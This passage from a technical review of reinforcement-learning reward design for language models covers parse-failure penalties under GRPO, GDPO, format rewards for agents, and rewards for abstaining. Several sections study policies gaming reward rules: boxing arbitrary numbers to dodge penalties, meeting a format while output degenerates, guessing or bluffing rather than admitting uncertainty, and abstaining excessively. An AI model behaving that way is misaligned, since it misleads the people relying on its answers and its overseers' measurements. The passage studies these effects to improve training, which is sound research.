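On a question that the policy cannot solve, the penalty for unparseable answers reinforces wrong answers that are parseable. GRPO raises the probability of every token in those responses, including the faulty reasoning, and it reinforces a bare guess as much as a serious attempt. Reducing the penalty to 0.01 doesn't help, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which scales the penalty back up.

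A large penalty for unparseable answers can reinforce wrong answers even when the group contains a correct one. A readable wrong answer earns 0, so its advantage is positive whenever the group's average reward is negative. This happens when the penalty times the number of unparseable answers exceeds the number of correct answers. For example, in a group with one correct, four wrong and three unparseable answers, a penalty of 0.5 subtracts 1.5 in total while the correct answer adds 1, so each wrong answer gets an advantage of +0.13. A penalty of 0.01 cannot have this effect in a group of eight that contains a correct answer.

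Two familiar remedies limit this side effect. Discarding groups without a correct answer removes the updates on questions the policy cannot solve, but also removes the training signal for format in those groups. Dropping the division by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does, makes the advantages in the harder group proportional to the penalty. They are +0.125 and −0.375 with a penalty of 0.5, and +0.0025 and −0.0075 with a penalty of 0.01.

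The same arithmetic can penalize correct answers on easy questions. *MC-GRPO* (2026) uses a reward for school mathematics problems that pays 2.0 for an exact match with the reference answer, 1.5 for a numerically equal answer in another form, and 0 otherwise. If all eight responses are correct and two of them use another form, ordinary GRPO gives the exact matches an advantage of +0.58 and the other two −1.73. The update then discourages those two correct answers as strongly as the unparseable answers in the harder group above. A deduction for bad format and a gate both have this effect too. The harm is smaller than it looks if the policy can easily switch to the preferred form, but the update also lowers the probability of the sound reasoning that led to those two answers.

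A parse-failure penalty has no effect once every response parses. With two correct answers and six readable wrong ones, both schemes give each correct answer an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. With eight readable wrong answers, both schemes give every answer zero. If 10% of responses fail to parse, 57% of groups of eight contain at least one failure. This drops to 8% of groups at a failure rate of 1%, and to under 1% at a failure rate of 0.1%. But the penalty stays strong in the few groups that still contain a failure. For example, one unparseable answer among seven wrong ones gets −2.65, and each wrong one gets +0.38.

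The penalty also has no effect when none of the eight responses parses, because all of them earn −0.5 and the advantages are zero. A penalty can therefore help the policy learn faster a format that it already produces sometimes, but it cannot teach one that never appears in the samples.

### Normalising each component separately

In all these examples, GRPO first adds the components into one reward and then normalises the total. Liu, Dong and colleagues, a team at NVIDIA, reverse the order in GDPO (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization). The method has three steps:

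1. Compute a separate advantage for each reward component within the group.
2. Multiply these advantages by the chosen weights and add them up.
3. Normalise the sums over the whole training batch, so that their scale doesn't grow with the number of components.

Their motive was that ordinary GRPO loses information. Suppose two responses can each earn two rewards of 0 or 1. If one response earns neither reward, GRPO gives the pair the same advantages whether the other earns one reward or both. *BalCapRL* (2026), a study of image captioning, proves more generally that GRPO gives the same advantages to combinations of rewards with the same weighted sum, whereas normalising each reward separately usually gives them different ones.

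Applying the method to the two groups of eight means splitting the reward into a correctness part (1 or 0) and a readability part (0 or −0.5). *C-MORAL* (2026), which uses GDPO to train models that modify molecules, calculates the standard deviation in the first step the same way as the examples above. In the easier group, the correctness part alone gives +1.73 to the correct answers and −0.58 to the rest. The readability part gives +0.58 to the six readable answers and −1.73 to the two unparseable ones. The table shows the sums before the batch step.

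| Group | Outcome | One total (GRPO) | Separate, equal weights | Separate, readability weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 correct, 4 wrong, 2 unparseable | Correct | +1.61 | +2.31 | +1.79 |
| | Wrong | −0.23 | 0 | −0.52 |
| | Unparseable | −1.15 | −2.31 | −0.75 |
| 6 wrong, 2 unparseable | Wrong | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.06 |
| | Unparseable | −1.73 | −1.73 | −0.17 |

Separate normalisation with equal weights does not help the harder group, where readability is the only component that varies. It makes the problem worse in the easier group, because it removes all pressure against readable wrong answers. The size of the penalty also no longer matters, so −0.01 would produce the same numbers as −0.5 in both groups.

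GDPO helps because it applies the weights after the normalisation. A readability weight of 0.1 cuts the push in the harder group to a tenth and keeps most of the pressure against wrong answers in the easier one. The designer can again control the size of the penalty, but through the weight rather than the reward. The batch step preserves these proportions because it divides every advantage in the batch by the same number. But if no question in the batch has a correct response, the division would scale the small push back up to full strength.

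Fixing the components' weights doesn't fix how much each one counts relative to the other. Suppose four of eight answers are correct, three are wrong and one is unparseable. At equal weights, a correct answer scores 2.00 more than a wrong one, but a wrong answer scores 3.02 more than an unparseable one, because dividing each component by its standard deviation gives more weight to the one that varies less. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) makes a similar criticism, that separate normalisation still weights rewards implicitly and that updates for conflicting goals can still interfere with one another.

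GDPO doesn't always break ties either. If three responses each earn a total of 1, two through the first reward and one through the second, and the rewards are weighted equally, each response's two advantages are equal in size and opposite in sign, so they cancel. Liu, Dong and colleagues give this example but state that GDPO would produce non-zero advantages. The advantages also cancel in the earlier group of two correct answers in bad format and six wrong answers in good format, so the model would learn nothing from it under GDPO unless the format weight were below 1, which would break the tie in an ordinary sum too.

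The experimental results favour GDPO modestly. Liu, Dong and colleagues trained models to call software tools, with a format reward of 0 or 1 and a correctness reward between −3 and 3, and averaged five runs of each method. The results for the model with 1.5 billion parameters were:

| Training method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the division by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
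| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

For a model with 3 billion parameters, GDPO's lead over GRPO shrank to 1.7 points in accuracy and 0.6 in format.

The third row shows the risk of dropping the division to keep a small penalty small. The team attributes the failure to unstable training. The reward scales may also have contributed, since correctness spans six points and format only one. When the responses in a group tie on correctness, the division amplifies their difference in format reward. Without it, the format reward may have been too weak to learn from, so dropping the division requires a format reward large enough, relative to the correctness reward, to affect training. The choice seems to matter much less when correctness is the only reward. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compared four variants of the GRPO formula on a model with about a billion parameters, and their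 average accuracies ranged only from 0.497 to 0.537.

Changing a reward's weight can have little effect when its goal is much easier than the other. In mathematics experiments, Liu, Dong and colleagues added a second reward for keeping responses within a length limit. Cutting that reward's weight from 1 to 0.75 and then to 0.5 hardly changed how often responses exceeded the limit, and violations clearly increased only at 0.25. Writing a readable answer is also easier than solving a hard problem, so moderately reducing the readability weight may change just as little.

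Verma tried a similar method on a search agent without success. The reward had five components, including answer quality, use of evidence and search cost, and none of four versions that normalised them separately beat a single total with a correctness gate. The evidence is thin, since one run crashed and another ran out of memory. Verma attributes the result to correlation between the components, which made their separate advantages partly cancel or conflict. Correctness and parseability are also linked, because the verifier never marks an unparseable answer as correct. In the easier group of eight, each unparseable answer is therefore penalised twice, by 0.58 for not being correct and by 1.73 for not being parseable.

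## How parse-failure penalties change what the model learns

Advantages describe a single update. Over a whole training run, the effect of a parse-failure penalty also depends on how well the policy follows the required format at the start and on what it can do to avoid the penalty. In experiments, a strict penalty ruined training for one base model, format rewards made no measurable difference to several others, and a small penalty helped a multi-turn agent.

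### A penalty of −1 for breaking the format

In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained ten base models with GRPO on school and competition mathematics. A base model's only training in following instructions comes from its original text data. The default reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no format term. For two of the models, the team also tried a stricter reward that gave −1 to any response that broke the required format, for example by putting the final answer outside a box.

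With the penalty, Llama-3.1-8B's responses quickly grew longer early in training without becoming more accurate, and training then collapsed. Under the default reward, the same model's average score on six benchmarks rose from 10.6 to 22.0. With the penalty, Qwen-2.5-7B followed the format from the start and did well at first, but it later lost accuracy and its chains of thought became much shorter. Under the default reward, its average rose from 40.3 to 55.2.

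Zeng and colleagues explain that many base models cannot yet follow the boxed-answer format, so the penalty falls on many correct attempts. Suppose two of eight responses are correct but unboxed, one is wrong but boxed, and five are wrong and unboxed. If the reward depends only on correctness, the two correct responses get an advantage of +1.73. With the penalty, every unboxed response gets a reward of −1 and the wrong boxed one gets 0, so the correct responses have an advantage of −0.38 and the wrong boxed one has +2.65.

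This explanation fits Llama better than Qwen, which seldom broke the format early on. Long reasoning may have become too risky for Qwen because it offers more chances to break the format or run out of tokens before giving a boxed answer. A long attempt without a boxed answer receives −1, while a quick wrong guess in a box receives 0. This would explain the shrinking chains of thought, but the experiment does not test it.

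The stricter reward also combined two changes, requiring the layout and giving a negative reward to responses that missed it. A third run that gave 0 to every badly formatted response would have separated their effects.

### Learning the layout without a format term

Hu and colleagues ran the experiment closest to that third run. Their policies learned the format from a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The reward function checks only the text between the answer tags, so a correct answer outside them earns 0. This favours the format without a separate reward term.

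The training setup also helped the policies produce correct, parseable answers. The prompt describes the tags, repeats that the answer must go inside them, and states that a program will extract the boxed result. It ends with the opening reasoning tag, so every response starts in the required format. The team removed questions that a language model never solved in a preliminary test and sampled 64 responses to each remaining question, which made it likely that at least one would be correct and parseable.

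In *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025) saw no significant difference in performance with or without format rewards, so they omitted them. They report this in a brief remark without figures.

Both teams used Qwen2.5 models, and one of the second team's models had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1's responses. Zeng and colleagues point out that Qwen2.5 base models follow instructions unusually well, which they attribute to the synthetic data in the models' original training. The results therefore show that a format reward is often unnecessary for such models, but they provide little evidence about whether a model like Llama-3.1-8B needs one.

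### A format rule that stopped runaway text

Some format rules do prevent a real failure. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-Zero*, trained a base model with a trillion parameters, using a reward of up to one point for correctness and one for format. They compared two format rules on a smaller model with 104 billion parameters:

- Format A required only a pair of tags around the reasoning.
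- Format B also required tags around the answer, and the response had to stop right after the last closing tag.

Under Format A, responses grew rapidly while the reward stayed flat. The team read them and found that the policy gave its answer and then continued with endless garbled text. Format B gave credit only to responses that stopped properly, and this growth did not occur. The team used Format B in all stages of training.

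Format A did not discourage the extra text, because a response satisfied the rule once it closed its reasoning tags. The training formula also gave longer responses more weight at that stage. The two rules differ in both the answer tags and the stopping requirement, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed, although the stopping requirement addresses the failure directly.

*PrAg-PO* used a rule with the same purpose, allowing fewer than 70 characters after the boxed answer, but the rule led to early collapse. Format B may be easier to satisfy because it sets no limit on what the policy writes inside the answer tags.

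### Invalid actions in multi-turn agents

An agent works on a task by issuing commands to a program, usually one per turn, and reading the results. Its equivalent of a parse failure is an invalid action, a command that the program cannot read or carry out.

*Agentic-TTT* (2026) compares training with and without a penalty for actions that fail parsing or break the action format. A penalty of 0.15 raised the agent's utility score from 0.467 (±0.027) to 0.510 (±0.012), and the share of attempts that used all six actions allowed per task fell from 21.2% to 13.3%.

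Improving the fine-tuning on examples before reinforcement learning helped about as much. Giving action tokens four times the normal weight at that stage raised the final utility from 0.464 to 0.510 and cut invalid actions from 4.08% to 1.72%.

The penalty suits agents better than it suited Llama-3.1-8B. An action that the program cannot execute makes no progress on the task and uses up a turn, so the penalty and the task reward usually favor the same behavior, whereas a badly formatted response to a math problem may still contain the right answer. The agent had also learned the format from examples before the penalty applied.

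Invalid actions can become very rare in training with such a penalty. *PGPO* (2026) reports the rates for two standard test environments, ALFWorld, a household simulation in text, and WebShop, a simulated online shop:

| Environment | Invalid actions, whole run | Invalid actions, last 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.33% | 0.04% |
| WebShop | 1.69% | 0.13% |

These figures lack a comparison run without the penalty, so ordinary learning may explain part of the fall. *PGPO* also notes that the penalty cannot distinguish useful valid actions from useless ones in a failed attempt.

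*My FAULT* (2026) tracked how often the model issued correctly formatted commands that changed nothing. These rose from 2.6% to 3.8% of steps during training under GRPO with a format penalty, but fell from 3.0% to 1.7% under the paper's method, which adds penalties based on the model's diagnosis of its mistakes. Each figure comes from a single run, and the paper makes no causal claim.

Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, penalize the result of an action rather than its format. They subtract a fixed amount whenever the environment returns an observation that the agent has already seen in the same attempt. In one ALFWorld example, an agent repeats an impossible action and gets the same failure message until its turns run out. If every failure produces the same message, the penalty applies to each failure after the first,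 whichever action caused it. The agent does not write the observations, so it can avoid the penalty only by reaching a different state. They report higher success rates than recent methods on ALFWorld and WebShop, with fewer invalid and repeated actions.

For long attempts, a training method must also specify which turns the penalty affects. *DualSQL* (2026) trains several agents together to write database queries, and its preliminary runs often collapsed into broken formats. If an attempt ends with a format error, the method excludes the earlier turns from the update so that the error does not discourage the valid reasoning before it. Ordinary GRPO on a mathematics question lacks this protection because it applies the same advantage to every token of the response.

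### When the safest format is a guess

A format reward can also teach an agent to stop acting. In *FrameThinker*, He, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long videos. The model could request frames from a chosen part of the video, look up the frame number for a given time, or answer. It first learned these actions from 2,392 examples.

When the team added a format reward about as large as the accuracy reward, the number of actions dropped rapidly early in training. Their explanation is that a direct answer, even a random guess, earned the format reward with little risk, whereas each action could cause a format error and a reward of zero.

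Suppose that a model's direct answers are always well formatted and correct 30% of the time. Its attempts with tools break the format 20% of the time and are otherwise correct half the time. If the only reward is one point for a correct answer, using tools is better, with an average reward of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 against 0.3. If good format earns another point, attempts with tools average 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 and direct answers average 1 + 0.3 = 1.3, so the model earns more by answering directly.

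He and colleagues removed the format reward. An invalid action already ended the attempt and ruled out the accuracy reward, so training still favoured correctly formatted actions. The same is true in any environment where a format error already makes success impossible. A further penalty there discourages format errors more strongly, but it also discourages the behaviour that risks them.

### Adapting to the extraction rule

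If a verifier reads the last boxed expression, a policy gains by ending every response with a box, which is usually what the designer wants. But if a missing box earns −1 and a wrong boxed answer earns 0, the policy can gain a full point by adding a box with an arbitrary number to an unfinished attempt. The rate of parse failures would then fall to zero without the policy solving any more questions. A verifier that accepts a match in any box would instead encourage the policy to box several candidate answers in the same response.

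Under Format A, the policy satisfied the rule while the rest of its response deteriorated into garbled text. He and colleagues saw something similar when they gave a bonus for every action, whether or not the final answer was correct. The policy repeated the same simple action, and its reasoning became repetitive too. Giving the bonus only for correct answers stopped this collapse, but the policy still learned some actions that made no sense, such as requesting different frames from the ones its reasoning had just chosen. The team added a program that checks whether actions agree with the reasoning, and gave zero reward to attempts that failed.

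Training a model to follow the extraction rule can also distort measurements of its progress. Suppose a base model solves 40% of a set of questions but boxes only half of its correct answers. Its measured accuracy is 20% under a verifier that requires a box. If training teaches the model only to box every answer, its measured accuracy doubles to 40%. Also scoring the model with a more lenient extractor before and after training would show that its ability to solve the questions hadn't changed.

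### Choosing a penalty and watching its effects

The same lenient extractor can help a designer decide whether to use a penalty at all. Before training, the designer can sample responses from the starting model and use the extractor to count correct answers in the wrong layout. If there are hardly any, a format term will make little difference, but if there are many, a strict penalty will suppress the responses that are most useful for training the policy.

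Simplifying the prompt is an easy first remedy. Zeng and colleagues used simpler prompts for Llama-3.1-8B and several other models because complex prompts often destabilised training in models that followed instructions poorly. A larger starting model may also need less help. Tang and colleagues needed a hand-designed reward to get structured reasoning from their 104-billion-parameter model, but their trillion-parameter model organised its reasoning into numbered steps without one. They still rewarded both models for using the tags.

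Fine-tuning on examples can teach a model the required answer format before reinforcement learning begins, but the evidence on its side effects is mixed. Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-Small-24B on short worked solutions for 100 or 500 steps. This raised the model's accuracy at first but lowered its final accuracy after reinforcement learning, and 500 steps lowered it more than 100 did.

Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *T²PO*, instead fine-tuned agents on their own successful attempts. The success rate on WebShop was 81.6% with this stage and 61.3% without it. They also found that too much fine-tuning weakened the model's reasoning, and they stopped after at most five passes through the data. Brief fine-tuning on the model's own well-formatted successes therefore looks safer, although the two experiments differ too much to compare directly.

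Wang and colleagues also show how to combine lenient parsing with a small penalty. A strict parser first checks that the output has exactly one reasoning section and one action section, and no characters from other languages. If this check fails, a relaxed parser passes the first action it finds to the environment, and the final reward drops by 0.1. A malformed but useful action can therefore still lead to success, but the agent earns more if it formats the action correctly. The team applied the same penalty to every method it compared, so the results do not show how much the penalty helped.

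When a math response has no \boxed{} answer, the verifier can look for the answer elsewhere in the text and deduct a little for the formatting. A deduction of 0.1 still leaves correct answers with much higher rewards than wrong ones, although GRPO will magnify it in groups where the rewards don't otherwise differ.

The evidence on when to apply the penalty is indirect. Introducing it only after the policy has mostly learned the format would protect correct attempts early in training, when Llama-3.1-8B had trouble. The delay might not have helped Qwen-2.5-7B, which already followed the format and got worse later. A designer who delays the penalty therefore still has to watch for harm afterwards, and may do better to remove it once parse failures are rare.

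Several patterns in the training logs can reveal such harm:

| Pattern | Where it appeared | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Responses lengthen but accuracy or reward stays flat | Llama-3.1-8B in Zeng and colleagues; Format A in Tang and colleagues | The policy is struggling with the layout, or writing on after the answer |
| Accuracy and reasoning length fall together | Qwen-2.5-7B in Zeng and colleagues | Short attempts have become safer than long ones |
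| Tool use drops early in training | He and colleagues | Direct guesses have become safer than actions |
| Valid actions that do nothing become more common | *My FAULT* | The policy satisfies the format without making progress |

Average response length is hard to interpret alone, so Zeng and colleagues also tracked the share of responses cut off at the token limit and the average length of the rest. For most of their models, fewer than 5% of responses were cut off and the rest grew longer, which suggests that the reasoning itself was expanding. A high share of Mistral-7B-v0.1's responses were cut off, and many of its outputs were gibberish in several languages.

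That model had no format penalty, so these patterns do not prove that a penalty is the cause. Mistral-7B also produced longer responses without better accuracy when its training questions were too hard. A short run from the same checkpoint with the penalty switched off is a more reliable test. If accuracy recovers only in that run, the penalty is probably the cause.

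## Penalties, guessing and the option to say "I don't know"

Unless the parser has a rule for abstentions, an honest "I don't know" incurs the parse-failure penalty.

### When an abstention counts as a parse failure

General-Reasoner gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, presumably 0 for a wrong one, and −0.5 for an unparseable one. A guess with probability p of being right therefore earns p on average, while "I don't know" earns −0.5 because it counts as unparseable. Guessing is better by at least half a point, even on a question that has no answer. If a group consists of wrong guesses and one "I don't know", GRPO reinforces the guesses.

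Removing the penalty does not make abstaining worthwhile. If wrong answers and abstentions both earn 0, guessing still has a higher expected reward whenever the guess has any chance of being right. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, trained two models on factual questions with this reward, and both stopped abstaining entirely. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had abstained on 32.5% of the questions before training. Its correct answers rose from 23.0% to 37.0%, but its wrong answers rose from 44.5% to 63.0%.

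Ravikumar (2026) points out in *The Missing "I Don't Know"* that common benchmarks create the same incentive. Declining to answer scores zero, while a blind guess on a four-choice question scores 0.25 on average.

A penalty for wrong answers, such as the one in GRPO-LEAD (described later with length rewards), does not discourage guessing if the verifier also counts "I don't know" as wrong. Abstention needs its own reward and a fixed form that the parser can recognise. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) accepts "I don't know" inside the same box as an ordinary answer.

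### The break-even chance

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong or unparseable answer earns −λ. An attempt with a chance p of being right then earns on average

p − λ(1 − p)

This is positive, and so better than abstaining, when

p > λ/(1 + λ)

The break-even chance is 0.5 for a penalty of 1, 0.67 for a penalty of 2 and 0.91 for a penalty of 10. C. K. Chow published the rule in 1970 for recognition systems that can reject an input.

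The break-even chance of being right is the reward for abstaining minus the reward for a wrong answer, divided by the reward for a right answer minus the reward for a wrong answer. With General-Reasoner's values, and abstention treated as a parse failure, this is −0.5/1 = −0.5. A chance can't be negative, so guessing always has the higher expected reward. Raising the reward for abstention to 0 only raises the break-even chance to 0. Abstaining can be worthwhile only if a wrong answer earns a lower reward than abstaining does.

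*TIAR* (2026) points out that the common rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer set the same threshold of 0.5 for every question. It proposes basing the reward for abstaining on p̂, the policy's success rate on the question. This reward is the expected loss avoided minus the expected gain given up, which comes to 1 − 2p̂ with these values. Answering has an expected reward of 2p̂ − 1, so the break-even point is still 0.5, but on either side of it the gap between answering and abstaining is twice as large as when abstaining always gets 0.

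A separate penalty for unparseable answers gives a model with unreliable formatting more reason to abstain. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) deducts an extra 0.5λ for a malformed response, for a total penalty of 1.5λ. If a share f of attempts is malformed, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of a correct answer, p, exceeds λ(1 + 0.5f)/(1 + λ). With λ = 2 and a quarter of attempts malformed, this threshold rises from 0.67 to 0.75, which the model can reach only if every readable answer is correct.

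### A test on grade-school mathematics

The rule can also predict which penalty will make a model abstain. If the starting model answers correctly with probability p, answering and abstaining have the same expected reward when the penalty is λ* = p/(1 − p). The model should keep answering if the penalty is below λ* and move towards abstaining if it is above.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested this prediction on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and GSM8K. They sampled eight responses to each of 2,000 training problems, and 70.1% of the model's answers were correct, which gives λ* = 0.701/0.299 = 2.34. They then trained the model for 100 steps at each of four penalties, using GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. Before training, the model abstained on 2% of 500 held-out problems.

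| Penalty λ | Multiple of 2.34 | Break-even accuracy | Runs | Abstention after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 2 | 1% and 3% |
| 1.88 | 0.8 | 0.65 | 1 | 3% |
| 2.93 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 6% |
| 9.38 | 4 | 0.90 | 2 | 99% or more |

The run at 1.25 times the predicted threshold kept answering because the model improved. Its accuracy on the training problems it answered passed 0.75 within 40 steps, after which answering earned more reward on average than abstaining. Skipping hard problems could produce the same rise without any learning, but accuracy also rose from 0.71 to 0.79 in one run at the smallest penalty, where the model hardly abstained. At the harshest penalty, answering would have earned more than abstaining only above 0.90 accuracy, and the two runs reached 0.80 and 0.77 before the model stopped answering.

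After training with the harshest penalty, the model abstained even on problems that it had solved in all eight samples. If each problem were treated separately, answering these would earn more than abstaining, because the model is nearly certain to be right and the threshold is 0.90. But an update that encourages abstention on one problem can encourage it on others too. Suppose the model always solves the easy half of the problems and solves the hard half 40% of the time. At a penalty of 9.38, answering earns 1 on the easy half and 0.4 − 9.38 × 0.6 = −5.23 on the hard half, an average of −2.1. If the model's tendency to abstain is the same for both halves, training pushes it to abstain on everything.

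Bottman and Oblomkov measured this kind of spillover on other tasks but not in the abstention runs, so it is only a likely explanation here. The spillover is not always complete, since at a penalty of 2.93 the model abstained on 11% of the problems it had solved at most five times out of eight, but on only 1% of the rest. The test also shows only that the tipping point for one small model lies between penalties of 2.93 and 9.38.

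The abstention runs belong to a wider study of rewards given for unchecked claims. In the programming version, a model can call a program correct and earn a guaranteed amount b, because tests cannot confirm the claim. Or it can call the program buggy and earn r if it supplies an input that makes the program fail. If these attempts succeed with probability p, they earn more on average than bluffing when pr/b exceeds 1. No run that started above 1 ended in near-constant bluffing, and some that started slightly below 1 recovered because the model's attempts improved in time. On a logic task with a starting ratio of 0.95, all four runs with a real check recovered, while all four control runs, which rewarded attempts at random at the starting success rate, collapsed. Setting r too high also did harm. At a ratio of 3, two code models called about half of the correct programs buggy. Bottman and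 Oblomkov recommend rewarding honest attempts generously at first and cutting the reward once the success rate has risen. The equivalent for abstention, which they did not test, is to start with a small λ and raise it later.

### Penalties in the prompt and in training

A developer could instead tell a finished model about the penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues tried this with 11 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. They told each model that it would get 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for "I don't know", and would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer. They then asked it to maximise its expected score. At a penalty of 100, answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than 99% likely to be right.

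On GSM8K, abstention stayed near zero at every penalty. No model abstained on any of 1,273 medical exam questions, although error rates ranged from 6% to 36%. Even at a 6% error rate, a penalty of 100 per wrong answer gives an average score of 0.94 − 6 = −5.06, whereas declining every question would score 0. On graduate-level science questions, some models did abstain more when the penalty rose. GPT-4o abstained on 4.9% of them without a penalty and on 20.8% at a penalty of 100. In one GSM8K response, DeepSeek-V3 wrote that "I don't know" was the safest reply and then gave a wrong number.

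These models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may respond better. Ravikumar cites a 2025 index that subtracts 1 point for a wrong answer and nothing for abstaining. Only three of 36 models scored above zero on it.

Putting the penalty into the reward had a much larger effect. Mohamadi and colleagues call this Reinforced Hesitation. They trained separate copies of Qwen3.5-4B on the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems:

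| Penalty λ | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% | 95.8% |

A penalty of 1 nearly halved the wrong answers and reduced correct ones by less than one point. Raising the penalty from 5 to 10 removed another 2.5 points of wrong answers but also 19 points of correct ones. That tradeoff is still worthwhile if an error really is ten times as bad as a correct answer is good. With errors weighted that way, the average score is 0.35 for the model trained with a penalty of 10 and 0.30 for the one trained with a penalty of 5. For most uses the lost correct answers would outweigh the avoided errors, so λ should reflect how harmful an error actually is.

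Mohamadi and colleagues also trained one model on varying penalties, each stated in the prompt. Even after this training, the stated penalty had only a weak effect on how often the model abstained. Its abstention rate changed by 8 percentage points across the range of penalties, compared with 34 for the separately trained models.

### Paying for a justified abstention

A flat reward for "I don't know" treats a considered refusal and a lazy one alike. Liang and colleagues reward the explanation as well. Their training questions carry labels that mark them as answerable or unanswerable, for example because the question asks for x² + y without defining y. Every response can earn 1 for correct format, and a boxed "I don't know" qualifies. The rest of the reward depends on the label:

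| Response | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | – |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know", no correct explanation | −1 | 0.3 |
| "I don't know", correct explanation of what is missing | −1 | 1 |

The policy does not see whether a question is labelled answerable. Suppose it would solve the question half the time if the question were answerable. Abstaining and correctly explaining what is missing then has a higher expected reward than answering once the chance that the question is unanswerable exceeds 60%. Without a correct explanation, that chance must exceed 83%.

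The team started from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, fine-tuned it on 4,600 examples and then applied GRPO. The table compares versions on their own test set:

| Version | Correct on answerable questions | Abstained on answerable questions | Abstained on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% |
| Fine-tuning only | 55.4% | 17.3% | 51.9% |
| Full training, needless abstention costs 0 | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% |
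| Full training, needless abstention costs 0.5 | 57.1% | 22.8% | 63.9% |
| Full training, needless abstention costs 1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% |
| No unanswerable questions in training | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% |

Fine-tuning produced most of the gain in justified abstention. The next stage needed a penalty for needless abstention, because without it the model declined more than a third of the answerable questions. As Liang and colleagues conclude, the method preserves performance on answerable questions relative to the starting model, but training without unanswerable questions gave 10 points more accuracy. The method also needs labels for answerability, which many mathematics datasets lack, and a second model to check the explanations.

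### When the policy abstains too much

The main objection to rewarding abstention is that a policy can learn to abstain too often. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* that simply adding an intermediate reward for a safe fallback makes training brittle.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in a group, which magnifies even a small reward for abstaining when every other response is wrong. Gao and colleagues found that, among the groups that affected abstention early in training, the most common kind contained only wrong answers and abstentions. In their pilot runs, rewards of 1, 0 and −1 often led the policy to abstain on every question, after which all rewards were equal and learning stopped.

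Their own method, KARL, rewards abstention only if no response in the group is correct. If at least one is correct, it penalises abstentions as heavily as wrong answers. A first stage uses the 1/0 reward on part of the data, so that the policy learns to answer before it learns to abstain. The results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on factual questions were:

| Training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
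| None | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| Rewards of 1 and 0 | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| Rewards of 1, 0 and −1 | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |

Training with the three fixed rewards produced fewer correct answers than no training. But if a wrong answer subtracts as many points as a correct answer adds, this training scores 23.4 points, compared with 12.6 for the 1/0 reward and 26.0 for KARL. By that measure, the extra caution did only slight harm.

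*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports a more serious collapse. The team trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard factual questions, chosen so that answering everything would lose points on average. On 500 questions that the model could answer, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten steps in all three runs. When forced to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control that removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, the median stayed at 1.000, which is direct evidence that penalties on hard questions can stop a model from answering easy ones.

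The training curve can hide such a collapse, because the average reward rises towards zero as the model stops answering. A common safeguard, a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, did not prevent it. Both the effect of that penalty and the reward signal weaken as the probability of answering approaches zero.

Some policies recover from excessive abstention. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model answered almost nothing for about 6,000 steps and then started answering again. In a logic-puzzle experiment by Mohamadi and colleagues, a model with a penalty of 10 abstained on 97% of easy puzzles around step 80 but on only 10% by step 300. With a penalty of 20, the model ended up abstaining on everything.

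Once answers are rare, dividing by the standard deviation also removes the effect of the chosen penalty size. If one response in a group of eight answers and seven abstain, its advantage is +2.65 if right and −2.65 if wrong, whatever the value of λ. Every penalty then acts like a penalty of 1. With λ = 4.5, the policy should answer only when its chance of being right is above 0.82, but training on these groups pushes it to answer whenever that chance is above 0.5.

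Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training. The policy always answers and reports a confidence c between 0 and 1, and the developer applies the λ/(1 + λ) threshold only at deployment. The reward for the report is 1 − (Y − c)², where Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Used alone, this reward favours failing on hard questions. A policy that solves 30% of them and reports 0.3 averages 0.79, while one that solves none and reports 0 averages 1. Adding 2 points for each correct answer raises the first average to 1.39 and leaves the second at 1, so the policy that solves more questions scores higher.

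With this reward, the smaller model's share of answered questions rose from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The team read the model's confidence from its internal activations and did not test confidence stated in words. Mohamadi and colleagues compared abstention training with training a model to state its confidence, and abstention training scored higher on MATH at every nonzero penalty.

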